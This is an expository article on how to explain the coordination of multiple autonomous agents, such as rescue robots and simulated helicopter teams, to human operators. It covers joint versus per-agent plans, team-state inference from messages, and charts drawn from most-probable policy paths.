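# Explaining coordination among multiple autonomous agents to human operators

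## What does an operator of several agents need to have explained?

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs that act in the same environment, often towards a common goal. Researchers have built such systems for warehouse work, search and rescue, and simulated military missions. The agents may run for long stretches without help, but a person usually supervises them and must step in when a task is beyond them or something breaks. That person needs to know how the agents are working together, which is harder to see than what any one of them is doing. Work on explaining coordination tries to provide this knowledge as part of explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. It also draws on older theories of what it takes for a group to act together.

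*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) gives a small example in which one aerial robot and two ground robots have three jobs in a disaster area. The aerial robot and one ground robot must work together to rescue a victim. Removing an obstacle takes both ground robots. Any of the three robots can fight a fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. In the most likely run, the aerial robot and ground robot 2 rescue the victim, the two ground robots then remove the obstacle, and the aerial robot fights the fire.

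Each robot here is an agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal. The operator is the person who supervises the agents and can redirect or stop them, but is not one of them. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The robots in this example learn their policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. An episode is one run from start to finish. A joint plan, such as the three-step sequence above, states for the whole team which agents do which tasks, together or apart, and in what order.

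What can be explained depends a good deal on whether control is centralised or decentralised. Under centralised control, one policy chooses actions for all N agents by mapping their joint state (x¹, …, xᴺ) to a probability distribution over joint actions (a¹, …, aᴺ). Under decentralised control, each agent acts on its own observations, using a policy that maps only its local state to probabilities for its own actions. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that such agents act without a common clock and that each observes only its own contribution to a shared task. The distinction applies to execution rather than training, since some methods train agents on information about the whole team and then leave each to act on local observations.

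### What no single robot's plan contains

Suppose the operator receives a separate task list for each of three robots. The aerial robot's list is "rescue victim, fight fire", ground robot 1's is "remove obstacle", and ground robot 2's is "rescue victim, remove obstacle". The operator can match the task names and guess who works with whom when there is one victim and one obstacle, but the guesses become less reliable with four victims and six robots. The lists also leave out some facts that the operator can't recover by comparing them.

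- Who shares a task. The entry "rescue victim" would look the same on the aerial robot's list if that robot could do the job alone.
- What must happen at the same time. Both partners have to complete the rescue in the same step, so whichever arrives first must wait. Seen by itself, a waiting robot looks like a stalled one.
- What must come first. No robot can get to the fire until the obstacle has gone. The aerial robot takes no part in removing it, so the aerial robot's own list has no trace of the step on which its second task hangs.
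- What has no fixed order. Nothing in the rules puts the victim before the obstacle. The ground robots could clear the obstacle first, and then ground robot 1 could fight the fire while the other two carried out the rescue. An operator who takes the usual sequence for a rule will mistake a harmless change of order for a fault.
- Who depends on whom. In the likeliest run, ground robot 1 cannot begin its only task until ground robot 2 has finished with the victim, and the aerial robot relies on both of them for access to the fire.
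- How the team adapts if one member fails. This depends on which robots can replace which, and on what the team has already done.

A notation from the 1990s makes the last two items more exact. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, a set of general teamwork rules for software agents. A designer using STEAM specifies whether a team task needs all of its members' roles (AND), needs any one of them (OR), or has one role that depends on another. If A is the aerial robot's part and G1 and G2 are the ground robots' parts, then the rescue is A ∧ (G1 ∨ G2), the obstacle is G1 ∧ G2, and the fire, which has to wait until the obstacle is out of the way, is A ∨ G1 ∨ G2.

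The consequences of a breakdown follow from these formulas. If the aerial robot fails at the start, the team cannot rescue the victim, but the ground robots can still clear the obstacle and fight the fire. If either ground robot fails at the start, the remaining two robots can rescue the victim but cannot reach the fire. Once the obstacle is gone, the team can lose one ground robot and still do both. An operator deciding whether to send a replacement, and how urgently, would want to know this, but it isn't on any robot's individual list.

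The formulas give only what the robots could still do. The robots may not actually do it, and a learned policy trained without missing teammates may produce entirely different behavior. In one run of Tambe's simulated attack helicopters, the company halted at a holding point while a single scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM deals with such cases by looking for a substitute: the agents work out who has the right capabilities, rule out anyone whose present role is already critical, announce the change to the team, and drop the substitute's conflicting commitments. An operator therefore needs to know whether the team has such a procedure and who the possible substitutes are.

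There is some indirect evidence that people in charge of teams look for facts of this kind. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a simulated evacuation run by 11 to 20 agents at several sites. In trial runs, checking on progress sometimes took "frantic phone calls" between operators in different US states. Putting all the computers in one room did not solve the problem, because the agents were so diverse that an observer could hardly work out the team's state from their separate screens. The system's builders recalled these difficulties but did not measure them, so experiments are still needed to show how much mental work separate views require.

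Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) studied this more systematically in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*. They gave 26 experts in swarm robotics a scenario in which drones look for survivors after a hurricane, and asked what the experts would want to know to find the fault if the swarm suddenly stopped or missed some of the casualties. The experts asked most often about agreement within the swarm (18 times), with questions such as "How many robots detected the casualties?" They asked about paths 14 times, the assignment of tasks 8 times and communication 6 times. One expert wanted to know how well the robots were synchronised. Others asked why one cluster of robots was better for a task than another, and what would happen if a different cluster took it.

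Most of these questions are about the group and could not be answered from one robot's log. But the respondents were mostly researchers and students, and they were imagining a failure rather than supervising robots. Naiseh and colleagues also restrict their findings to swarms, excluding multi-robot systems whose members carry out both individual and group plans. The rescue team is such a system, so the survey makes it plausible that its operator would ask about joint behaviour but does not show which questions would come first.

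### Why theorists treat a joint plan as something more

Well before anyone tried to explain learned policies, AI researchers and philosophers asked what distinguishes a team from several individuals acting at the same time. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Nobody would call ordinary traffic teamwork, even though the drivers act simultaneously and are coordinated by signs and rules.

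In their convoy, driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver merely intends to play their own part and knows that the other intends the same. If A realises that A doesn't know where B lives, A has no reason to keep leading and may speed away. If B recognises the road, B may pull over to enjoy the view. Even if neither happens, the possibility can mislead B, who sees A make a turn, wrongly concludes that A has given up, and makes other plans.

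Levesque and colleagues' remedy is joint commitment, the basis of what they call joint intention. It rests on mutual belief, in which each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A team is jointly committed to a goal when its members mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it and that they all want it. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible may stop pursuing it, but becomes committed to telling the others. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argue that agents accept this overhead because it lets them share a load despite certain failures and misunderstandings. In the rescue example, a ground robot that found the obstacle immovable would be committed to telling its partner, whereas Tambe's waiting helicopters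 had no such arrangement.

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, reach a similar conclusion using a different theory, called SharedPlans. In their example, Kate makes the appetiser for a dinner, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan for the meal, they need a mutually believed recipe, which may still be incomplete, and individual or joint plans for the separate dishes. They must also intend that the meal get made and that each other's parts succeed. Kate needs to know if Dan wants the only pan at the same time as she does, but not how he makes lasagne. Similarly, an operator can probably do without the details of how one robot does its own task, as long as the division of labour and the points of conflict are clear.

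Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, report broad agreement across philosophy, AI and cognitive science that the plans behind collective activity amount to more than the sum of the members' plans for their own actions. Researchers disagree about what else these plans involve. The philosopher John Searle holds that they require a special kind of intention, of the form "we intend", which nothing simpler can replace. Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary intentions and beliefs are enough if they interlock in the right way. The choice between these views matters little for an operator, because on either view a separate list of each agent's plans leaves something out.

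These theories are not descriptions of the rescue robots, though. Grosz and Kraus offer theirs as a specification for building agents that collaborate properly, and a policy learned from rewards need not contain a recipe or a commitment. The two ground robots may meet at the obstacle simply because training rewarded it, with neither bound to report a failure to the other. An explanation that said they had "agreed" to meet would lead the operator to expect a robustness that the system may not have. A narrower point from the theories still applies, which is that relations between the agents' actions are facts in their own right and someone has to state them.

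### From explaining decisions to explaining a team

Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) made explaining multi-agent decisions to people a separate research programme in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, which appeared in the 2020 AAAI conference proceedings. They named the area xMASE, for explainable decisions in multi-agent environments. Their cases involve people whose preferences conflict. In one, a ridesharing system puts Bob in a taxi with Alice and drops her off first, which annoys him. The system could tell Bob that Alice's stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, while dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, or that sharing saves him $10. It then has to decide how much it may reveal about Alice.

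The aim of xMASE is to satisfy the user while taking fairness, envy and privacy into account. Bob is a party to the decision, but the operator of a rescue team is responsible for the outcome, so an explanation that satisfies the operator but leaves out an awkward dependency is a bad one. Kraus and colleagues even exclude the scheduling of tasks to machines, because they say it really involves a single agent. The 2022 rescue work, which Kraus co-authored, still cites the xMASE proposal as a starting point. As the number of agents grows, more of the available information is irrelevant to any given user and the relevant part is harder to pick out, a difficulty that certainly applies to operators too.

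There are two main ways to choose what to explain. One is a policy summary, a short account of what agents generally do under their policies. For the rescue team, Boggess and colleagues draw a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each of the three points at which the team completes a task. The model of the policy behind the chart has 63 states and 577 transitions, but the chart shows only the most likely path through it. For instance, it shows the aerial robot at the fire, but not that a ground robot could have gone instead.

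A query-based explanation answers a specific question from the operator. Boggess and colleagues handle three kinds of question: when agents do something, why they don't do it in a given state, and what they do under given conditions. One sample answer from their user study explains that two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither has detected it. These answers can cover situations that a summary omits, but the operator has to think of the question. An operator who doesn't know that the fire depends on the obstacle has no reason to ask about it, which is a good reason to show a summary first.

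The purpose of an explanation depends on when the operator receives it. Before a run, the operator uses it to check the proposed plan. *MAPS-X* (2020) presents motion plans for several robots so that a supervisor can follow each path and verify that the robots will not collide. Operators can also plan their own work around the order in which the agents are expected to finish their tasks.

Boggess and colleagues (2025) imagine an operator in the field who gets summaries and answers based on live data during a run, and uses them to prioritize urgent tasks or move resources. Operators have little time at this stage, and one expert surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues warned that reading an explanation in an emergency could distract the operator and slow their reaction. Live data may also be hard to collect. Kaminka and colleagues estimated that a team of 11 agents would have to send about 2,000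 messages in a run to report every start and finish of a plan, while the agents' normal work produced about 100. Their system therefore inferred the team's state from the messages the agents were already exchanging.

After a run, the operator wants to know what happened and perhaps what went wrong, and the explanation can draw on the actions recorded during that run. A forecast has no such record, so for decentralised teams Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and showing a representative one, such as the most frequent. The resulting diagram has the same form as a diagram of a real run, so the display has to label which it is showing. An operator who mistakes a forecast for a record may send a fire crew down a route that is still blocked.

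## Why can each agent's most likely plan give a false picture of the team?

Boggess and colleagues draw the rescue team's chart from a single path that the whole team follows, so its rows are consistent with one another. A simpler method would find the task sequence that each robot follows most often, regardless of what the others do in the same run, and put these sequences side by side. Even if each row correctly showed one robot's most likely plan, the team might never carry out all of these plans in the same run.

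Some notation makes the problem precise. Write a joint plan as z = (z₁, …, z_N), where zᵢ is agent i's part in it, and let P(z) be the probability that a run follows z. The probability that agent i plays a particular part, known as a marginal probability, is a sum:

Pᵢ(zᵢ) = the total of P(z) over all joint plans z in which agent i does zᵢ.

The most likely joint plan is the z with the largest P(z). Separate views instead show each agent's most likely part, the zᵢ with the largest Pᵢ(zᵢ). This probability is summed over all the runs in which the agent plays that part, regardless of who was with it. Two agents' most likely parts may therefore come from different runs, and there may be no run that contains both.

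### Two teams that lift a beam

Suppose that lifting a beam takes exactly two of three robots, and that the pairs share the work as follows.

| Pair that lifts | Probability | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | lifts | lifts | |
| 1 and 3 | 0.35 | lifts | | lifts |
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | | lifts | lifts |
| Probability that the robot lifts | | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

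Each robot lifts more often than not, so separate views show all three lifting, which never happens. The most likely joint plan has robots 1 and 2 lifting while robot 3 stays free. An operator who trusted the separate views would think the team had no robot to spare, when it always has one.

Printing the percentages next to each robot doesn't solve the problem. If three other robots had the same probabilities of lifting but decided independently, all three would lift together in 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.60, or about 29%, of runs, more often than any other combination. The operator would see the same three percentages for this team as for the first team, whose robots never all lift together.

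Separate views can also show too few agents on a task. Suppose robot 1 always lifts the beam with exactly one of robots 2, 3 and 4, whose probabilities of helping are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Each of these three is absent from about two thirds of the runs, so separate views show robot 1 lifting alone, which is also impossible. An operator might conclude that robot 1 needs no help and send the other three elsewhere, leaving robot 1 unable to lift the beam. Something similar could happen in the rescue team, where any of the three robots can fight the fire. If they do so about equally often, separate views will show nobody fighting it.

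The most likely joint plan can also mislead an operator. In the four-robot team, the most likely outcome is that robots 1 and 2 lift together, but this happens in only 34% of runs. An operator who saw only this plan would be wrong about which robot helps robot 1 about two times out of three. A better summary is that robot 1 lifts with one of the others.

### Why the error is easy to miss

Separate views can look accurate when someone checks them one agent at a time. In the three-robot team, they are right about exactly two robots in every run. The most likely joint plan is right about all three robots in 40% of runs and about only one in the rest, an average of 1.8. Counting correct robots therefore favours the separate views, even though they are never right about the whole team.

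Statisticians have long known a version of this result. *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models* (Lember and Koloydenko, 2010) discusses systems that pass through a series of hidden states while an observer sees only noisy signals. Each moment in the series corresponds to an agent. Choosing the most probable state at each moment gives the highest expected number of correct states, but the resulting sequence can have probability zero, for instance because it includes a jump that the system cannot make. On real data with only six hidden states, this method differed in accuracy by more than 13% from choosing the most probable whole sequence.

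One fix is to consider only sequences that can occur and pick the one with the most correct states on average. For the three-robot team, this picks robots 1 and 2, with an average of 1.8 correct robots against 1.7 and 1.5 for the other pairs. But Lember and Koloydenko found that this method can still return very improbable sequences. They also warn that the most probable whole sequence need not be typical. If a coin is biased towards heads, the most probable series of tosses is all heads, but nobody expects a long series to turn out that way. The most probable joint plan may be unrepresentative for the same reason when it has many steps.

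Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how much this error matters. In *Scene Transformer*, Ngiam, Caine and colleagues (2021) trained one version of a model to forecast each road user's path separately and another to forecast whole scenes. They tested both on pairs of interacting road users over eight seconds. To get joint forecasts from the first version, they took six possible paths for each road user, formed all 36 pairs, and kept the six pairs with the highest product of probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities amounts to assuming that the two road users move independently.

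The version trained on whole scenes was more accurate. For vehicles, its best forecast was off by 1.76 metres on average, against 2.08 for the paired separate forecasts, and the errors for pedestrians and cyclists fell by similar proportions. The gain was smaller on a stricter measure that requires a single forecast to be right about both road users: the miss rate fell from 55% to 50% for vehicles and did not improve for cyclists in the validation data. The two versions were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. Strangers in traffic are also not a team, and robots that must lift the same beam would probably depend on each other more.

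*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of forecasts of how people move, finds that researchers still mostly score one agent at a time and warns that such scores may hide inconsistencies between the agents' predicted paths. Tests of explanations can also miss whether people understand how the agents' actions fit together. If an experimenter asks only "Does robot 3 usually lift?", people who saw separate views will do well. In a 2025 study by Boggess and colleagues, people answered 3.1 of 6 questions correctly with separate graphs and 4.25 with a joint summary. The researchers suggest that the separate graphs may have misled participants about how the agents' actions fit together, but the study did not test this cause on its own.

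### When the two pictures agree

Side-by-side plans do give the most likely joint plan under some conditions, and two of these are easy to prove.

- The agents are statistically independent, meaning that what one does in a run gives no information about the others. Then P(z) = P₁(z₁) × … × P_N(z_N), and the product is largest when every factor is.
- One joint plan z* has a probability above one half. Agent i plays its part zᵢ* whenever the team follows z*, so Pᵢ(zᵢ*) ≥ P(z*) > ½, which leaves less than ½ for anything else the agent might do.

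An agent's most likely plan is guaranteed to match its part in the team's most likely joint plan only if the team follows that joint plan in more than half of runs. Suppose robot 1 lifts in 49% of runs, always as part of the same joint plan. In the other 51%, it recharges while its teammates do one of three different things, each in 17% of runs. Robot 1 lifts in the most likely joint plan, but its own most likely plan is to recharge.

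Neither condition is necessary, though. Suppose two robots both lift in 40% of runs, and each of the other three combinations occurs in 20%. The robots aren't independent and no joint plan reaches a probability of one half, but lifting is still each robot's most likely plan, and both lifting is the most likely joint plan.

Real teams may not often meet either condition. Their members are unlikely to be independent, because people build teams for tasks on which the members depend on one another. Decentralised control doesn't make the agents independent, because they still act in the same environment. For example, if ground robot 2 is late at the obstacle, ground robot 1 has to wait.

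A small team with a fixed routine could plausibly have a joint plan with a probability above one half, but this becomes less plausible as agents and tasks are added. When Boggess and colleagues ran a decentralised rescue team of nine agents with seven tasks 100 times, they got 100 different diagrams of who did what and in which order. If any joint plan were that likely, its diagram would have appeared dozens of times.

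Some of these differences may not matter to an operator. If one counts only who works with whom and ignores the order, several of the 100 runs might be the same, and a single division of labour might well account for more than half of them. So whether separate views are safe depends partly on how much detail they show. A designer who has logs of simulated runs can check this by counting the runs that contain the combination of plans shown side by side. If none do, the display would show the operator something the team never did in those runs.

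### Inferring a team's state from its messages

So far, the probabilities have been known, and the errors have come only from combining them wrongly. An observer of a live team often has to estimate the probabilities too. Kaminka and colleagues faced this problem with OVERSEER, the system they built to infer the state of their simulated evacuation team from the messages its agents exchanged.

They started with a separate recogniser for each agent, which used only that agent's messages. A message announcing the start or end of a plan gave firm evidence of what the agent was doing. Between messages, the recogniser relied on how long plans usually take. If a plan lasted 1/λ on average, the recogniser estimated the probability that the agent had finished it within a time τ as 1 − e^(−λτ), and raised the probability of the next plan accordingly. OVERSEER then combined every agent's most likely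 state to estimate the team's state.

Kaminka and colleagues compared these estimates with the team's actual state at 22 to 45 points in each of ten runs, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The average accuracy was under 4%.

The paper attributes this figure mainly to the scarcity of messages rather than to the beam problem. On average the agents sent one message for every 20 changes in their individual states, and some sent hardly any. Durations were also unreliable. The same travelling plan could take 15 seconds or almost two minutes depending on the route, and when the route planner crashed, the other agents waited a long time before giving up on it. A recogniser soon lost track of an agent that sent few messages. The probabilities were therefore poor before they were combined, and the study doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by combining them.

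The size of the team probably also made the score look worse. If an estimate counts as correct only when it is right about all 11 agents, recognisers that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would together score about 4%.

OVERSEER's main remedy was to drop the assumption that the agents were independent. Its coherence heuristic favors hypotheses in which teammates are carrying out the same joint plan. Suppose one member of the transport subteam announces that it has begun the transport operation. All members of this subteam are supposed to start it together, so OVERSEER infers that the others have started too. The transport operation is also part of a larger plan for the landing zone, which the transport and escort subteams share, so OVERSEER infers that the escorts have begun their part, although none of them has sent a message.

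The heuristic also rules out nearly all combinations of plans. The evacuation team followed a program with about 40 team plans. If each of 11 agents could be in any of them, there would be roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ (40¹¹) combinations, and only about 40 of those have all the agents in the same plan.

Coherence alone, with ties broken at random, raised accuracy by 15–30%, which must mean percentage points, since accuracy started at only 4%. The result was still far too inaccurate to rely on. Larger gains came from combining coherence with a model of how long plans last and knowledge of when the team normally communicates. For example, if some member always announces the end of a flight, silence is evidence that the team is still flying. With all three, accuracy ranged from 72% to 97% over the ten runs and averaged 84%. Coherence accounts for only part of the rise from 4% to 84%, although the other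 techniques were built on top of it.

Kaminka and colleagues also gave the task to people. Five novices received printed books of the messages from three of the runs, along with the team's structure, its plans and their average durations. They had unlimited time to write down what the agents were doing after each message. They averaged about 60%, and no more than 70% on their best run. One expert generally scored at least 15 percentage points higher. OVERSEER beat the expert on two runs and did clearly worse on the third.

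Few people took part, and the expert was one of the paper's authors, who already knew the test runs. The novices saw every agent's messages and could use the team's structure to connect them, so their 60% doesn't measure how well people do when they consider each agent separately. The result still suggests that working out a team's state from scattered evidence is hard even without time pressure. Nobody measured how much mental effort it took.

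### When assuming coordination hides its failure

A serious objection to the coherence heuristic is that it assumes the team is working together, when operators need to know above all if it has stopped. The final version of OVERSEER takes this assumption furthest. To save computation, it keeps one set of beliefs for the whole team instead of one for each agent, so it cannot represent cases where one member has moved on to the next team plan while a teammate is still on the previous one.

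*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) shows how such failures go undetected in a simulated team of one scout and two attack helicopters. At a waypoint, the attackers were supposed to land while the scout flew ahead. In one run, an attacker whose sensor had failed flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed.

The authors then went through all eight combinations of which helicopters detect the waypoint. One attacker monitored the team and always chose the most coherent hypothesis that fitted what it saw. The helicopters disagreed about the current plan in six of the eight cases. The attacker noticed four of these disagreements and raised no false alarms. In the two it missed, the attackers agreed with each other but not with the scout. The scout flies forward whether or not it has detected the waypoint, so its behaviour fitted either plan,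 and the monitoring attacker inferred that it was following the same plan as the attackers.

Kaminka and Tambe proved that choosing the most coherent hypothesis never raises a false alarm, provided that the observer's list of candidates includes the true hypothesis. If all members agree, the true hypothesis is among the most coherent ones. Any other hypothesis that is equally coherent also has everyone in agreement, so the observer raises no alarm whichever one it picks. Choosing the least coherent hypothesis has the opposite properties. It caught all six disagreements, but it also raised an alarm in the two cases where nothing was wrong.

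No fixed rule based only on coherence can avoid both missing real disagreements and reporting false ones. Suppose a teammate's behaviour looks the same under two plans, only one of which agrees with the others' plans. The observer has the same candidate plans in either case, so the rule produces the same result for both and is wrong in one of them.

One solution is to consider both the most and the least coherent hypotheses about the team. The team disagrees if even the most coherent hypothesis contains a disagreement, and agrees if even the least coherent one contains none. Otherwise, the observer has to check, for example by asking an agent. In the helicopter cases, this cut the number of checks from eight to four.

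Another solution is to have every member monitor the others. The scout caught both disagreements the attacker had missed, because an attacker that has landed looks different from one that is still flying. This works when, for any two plans the team might confuse, at least one member's visible behavior differs between them. An operator who can watch only a few agents would benefit from watching those members.

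In the OVERSEER paper, Kaminka and colleagues concede that the final version of their system cannot represent many coordination failures. They argue that the gain in accuracy and speed justifies this loss, and that with a few added checks the system can still detect many disagreements. They also cite the earlier proof that coherent hypotheses give no false alarms.

This answer is only partly convincing. The proof means that an operator can believe an alarm, but the objection is about missed alarms. The proof also covers only teams whose members all share every team plan, which was not true of the evacuation team with its transport and escort subteams. The 84% figure comes from runs in which the team always completed its task. Some of those runs included crashed agents, but the figure doesn't measure how often OVERSEER would miss a breakdown from which the team did not recover.

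According to Kaminka and Tambe, people watching the helicopter simulation usually noticed quickly that something had gone wrong, even when they didn't know what. Seeing one attacker on the ground and another flying away was enough. A display that uses coherence to fill in the states of agents that haven't reported can remove this kind of clue. It would be safer to mark which states the agents reported and which the system inferred, so that an operator who sees a scout "inferred" to be waiting with the others knows to call it and ask.

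## How is a joint plan extracted when one policy controls the whole team?

When one policy chooses every agent's action, each recorded step covers the whole team, so nobody has to combine separate plans afterwards. Boggess and colleagues' 2022 method turns sampled episodes into a graph of the team's situations, finds the most probable path through it, and charts the tasks the team completes along that path.

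Earlier work used a similar graph for single agents. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) groups situations in which an agent behaves similarly and graphs the probabilities of moving from one group to another. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists nine works that explain a policy through a substitute graph. For a team, each node has to be a joint state, with an entry for every agent.

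### From sampled runs to a graph

The full state of a team contains too much detail for a readable graph, so the user first picks some yes-or-no features. For the rescue team, six features record whether a robot detects each of three tasks (the victim, the obstacle and the fire) and whether it has completed each one. A robot detects a task only from a neighbouring grid square. With six features for each of three robots, 2¹⁸ = 262,144 joint states are possible, but the trained team reached only 63.

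*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) gives an example with only three bits per robot, which show whether it has completed the fire, obstacle and victim tasks. The team starts at (000, 000, 000). When robots II and III put out the fire, the state becomes (000, 100, 100). When robots I and II then remove the obstacle, it becomes (010, 110, 100). The bits that change at each step identify the task and the robots that completed it.

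The next step is to run the trained policy and record each sampled step as a transition between two joint states, labelled with the joint action. Counts of these transitions give estimates of their probabilities. For example, if the team was in some joint state 50 times and moved from there to a particular next state 30 times, that transition has an estimated probability of 0.6.

A transition's estimated probability depends on what its count is divided by. The 2022 paper mentions only "frequency counting", while the 2023 paper defines a separate distribution over next states for each joint action. Under that definition, if an action always has the same result, the transition gets a probability of 1, even if the policy chooses that action only once in a hundred times. Finding the path that the team is most likely to take requires dividing the transition's count by the number of all departures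 from the state, whatever the action.

### Finding the most probable path

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, so choosing the most likely next step each time may not produce the most likely path. Suppose the team rescues the victim first with probability 0.6 and clears the obstacle first with probability 0.4. If it rescues the victim first, it then finishes in one of two equally likely ways, so each of those paths has probability 0.3. If it clears the obstacle first, it finishes in one particular way with probability 0.9, which gives that path a higher probability of 0.36.

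| Path | First step | Second step | Probability of path | Sum of −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim first | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20 |
| Obstacle first | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.92 + 0.11 = 1.02 |

The more probable first step leads to the less probable plan. To find the most probable path without listing every path, Boggess and colleagues give each transition the weight −log(probability). Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest one. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can find it because no weight is negative.

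The algorithm always expands the unexplored state closest to the start. Here it expands "victim rescued" first, at a distance of 0.51, and finds a route to the goal of length 1.20. It then expands "obstacle cleared", which is closer to the start than the goal is, at 0.92. This gives a route of length 1.02, which replaces the first. The running time grows at most with the square of the number of joint states. Han, Katoen and Damman had already used the same conversion to find the most likely way for a system to violate a requirement, in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2009).

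Boggess and colleagues tried the method on teams of up to 19 agents, the most that their warehouse simulator provides. Some of their results are:

| Team | Joint states | Transitions | States on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, 3 robots | 63 | 577 | 8 |
| Rescue, 4 robots | 732 | 5,048 | 23 |
| Rescue, 5 robots | 839 | 4,985 | 24 |
| Foraging, 9 agents | 482 | 5,841 | 13 |
| Warehouse, 19 robots | 114 | 1,500 | 15 |

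A laptop produced each summary in under a second. The number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, but the number reached also depends on the task. The 19 warehouse robots reached far fewer joint states than the five rescue robots, and the warehouse chart has only two columns. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle many agents, but it did not test many agents with a long plan.

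### Reading cooperation off the chart

The last stage throws away most of the path. The algorithm goes through the joint states in order, notes which robots have just completed which task, and drops every state in which nobody has completed anything. The states that remain become columns. For the three-robot rescue team, three of the eight remain:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial robot | victim | | fire |
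| Ground robot 1 | | obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | victim | obstacle | |

Two robots with the same task in the same column of the chart did it together. This reading relies on the method's assumption that partners complete a shared task at the same step and each receive part of the reward. It also requires a separate name for each task. If a map has two victims and both are labeled "victim" in the chart, robots that finish separate rescues at the same step will look like partners.

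An empty cell means the robot finished nothing at that point, not that it was idle. For example, ground robot 1 may well be driving to the obstacle during the step shown in the first column.

### Charts against animations

Boggess and colleagues tested the charts on 116 people from university mailing lists, 107 of them under 35. Each participant answered two multiple-choice questions using charts in one trial and two using animations of the most probable path in the other. One sample question was which robots are required to remove obstacle B. The researchers randomly assigned which questions each participant answered with each format.

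Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with animations. They also rated both formats on seven scales, including satisfaction, understanding and trust. Charts scored significantly higher only for completeness, which is whether a format provided all the information needed to answer the questions. The average understanding rating was no higher for charts than for animations, even though participants answered twice as many questions correctly with charts.

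The paper describes the comparison of scores as a paired t-test and reports t(462) = −15.8, but a paired test on 116 people would have 115 degrees of freedom. Treating all 464 answers as independent, with 232 per format (116 people times two questions), gives 462. Each person gave four answers, so the answers aren't independent and the reported p-value is unreliable.

The difference is too large for this to matter much. If the reported standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4 describe people's scores, the standard deviation of the difference can't exceed 1.0. A correct paired test would then give a t of at least about 9.7.

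A bigger limitation is that both formats showed the whole team following the most probable path, so the result favours charts over animations but doesn't show whether a joint plan is better than separate views. There were also only four questions, and participants could look up the answers in the chart but had to watch for them in the animation. Boggess and colleagues suggest that an animation takes longer to use than a chart, which is plausible, but they didn't measure time or mental effort.

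A path also can't fully answer the sample question, because it shows which robots did a task but not which robots the task requires. Someone who assumed that a task requires every robot that did it would wrongly conclude from the rescue chart that the fire requires the aerial robot.

### How the most probable path can mislead

Even the most probable path may be unlikely to occur. Boggess and colleagues report the lengths of their paths but not the probabilities. If every transition had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole 8-state path in 21% of runs, and the five-robot team would follow its whole 24-state path in 0.6%.

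The path can also misrepresent what usually happens. In the example with two orders, the team rescues the victim first in 60% of runs, but the chart would show the obstacle first because those runs split between two continuations.

*Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) describes a more extreme case. A system takes one branch with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, yet the six most probable paths are all in the less likely branch. In the more likely branch, the system stays where it is for a long and variable time, so its runs are spread over many paths of different lengths. The most probable of these paths has a probability of only 0.006.

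Robots that wait for each other could cause the same problem. A step that changes no feature leads back to the same joint state, so waiting appears in the graph as a loop. If a wait lasts ten steps on average, the team leaves that state with a probability of about 0.1 at each step. The probability of any path through the state is multiplied by 0.1, even though the team always moves on eventually. This biases the method against plans that involve waiting, which is often part of cooperation. A designer can avoid this by removing the loops and rescaling each state's remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

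A more general solution is to look for the most probable chart, where a chart's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that produce it. Nánási, Vinař and Brejová (2012), in *Sequence Annotation with HMMs*, studied a similar problem in genetics, which was to find the most likely order of the states a model visits, regardless of how long it stays in each. They proved that this is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, so they drew several paths at random and kept the order that occurred most often. Their proof is about a different kind of model, but their sampling method is easy to apply here. One can make a chart for each sampled episode and keep the most common one, though this won't help if every episode gives a different chart.

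Counting whole episodes would also catch a worse error, a path that never occurred from start to finish. Such a path is possible even in a graph that Boggess and colleagues call sound, because they mean only that every transition in it occurred at least once in the samples.

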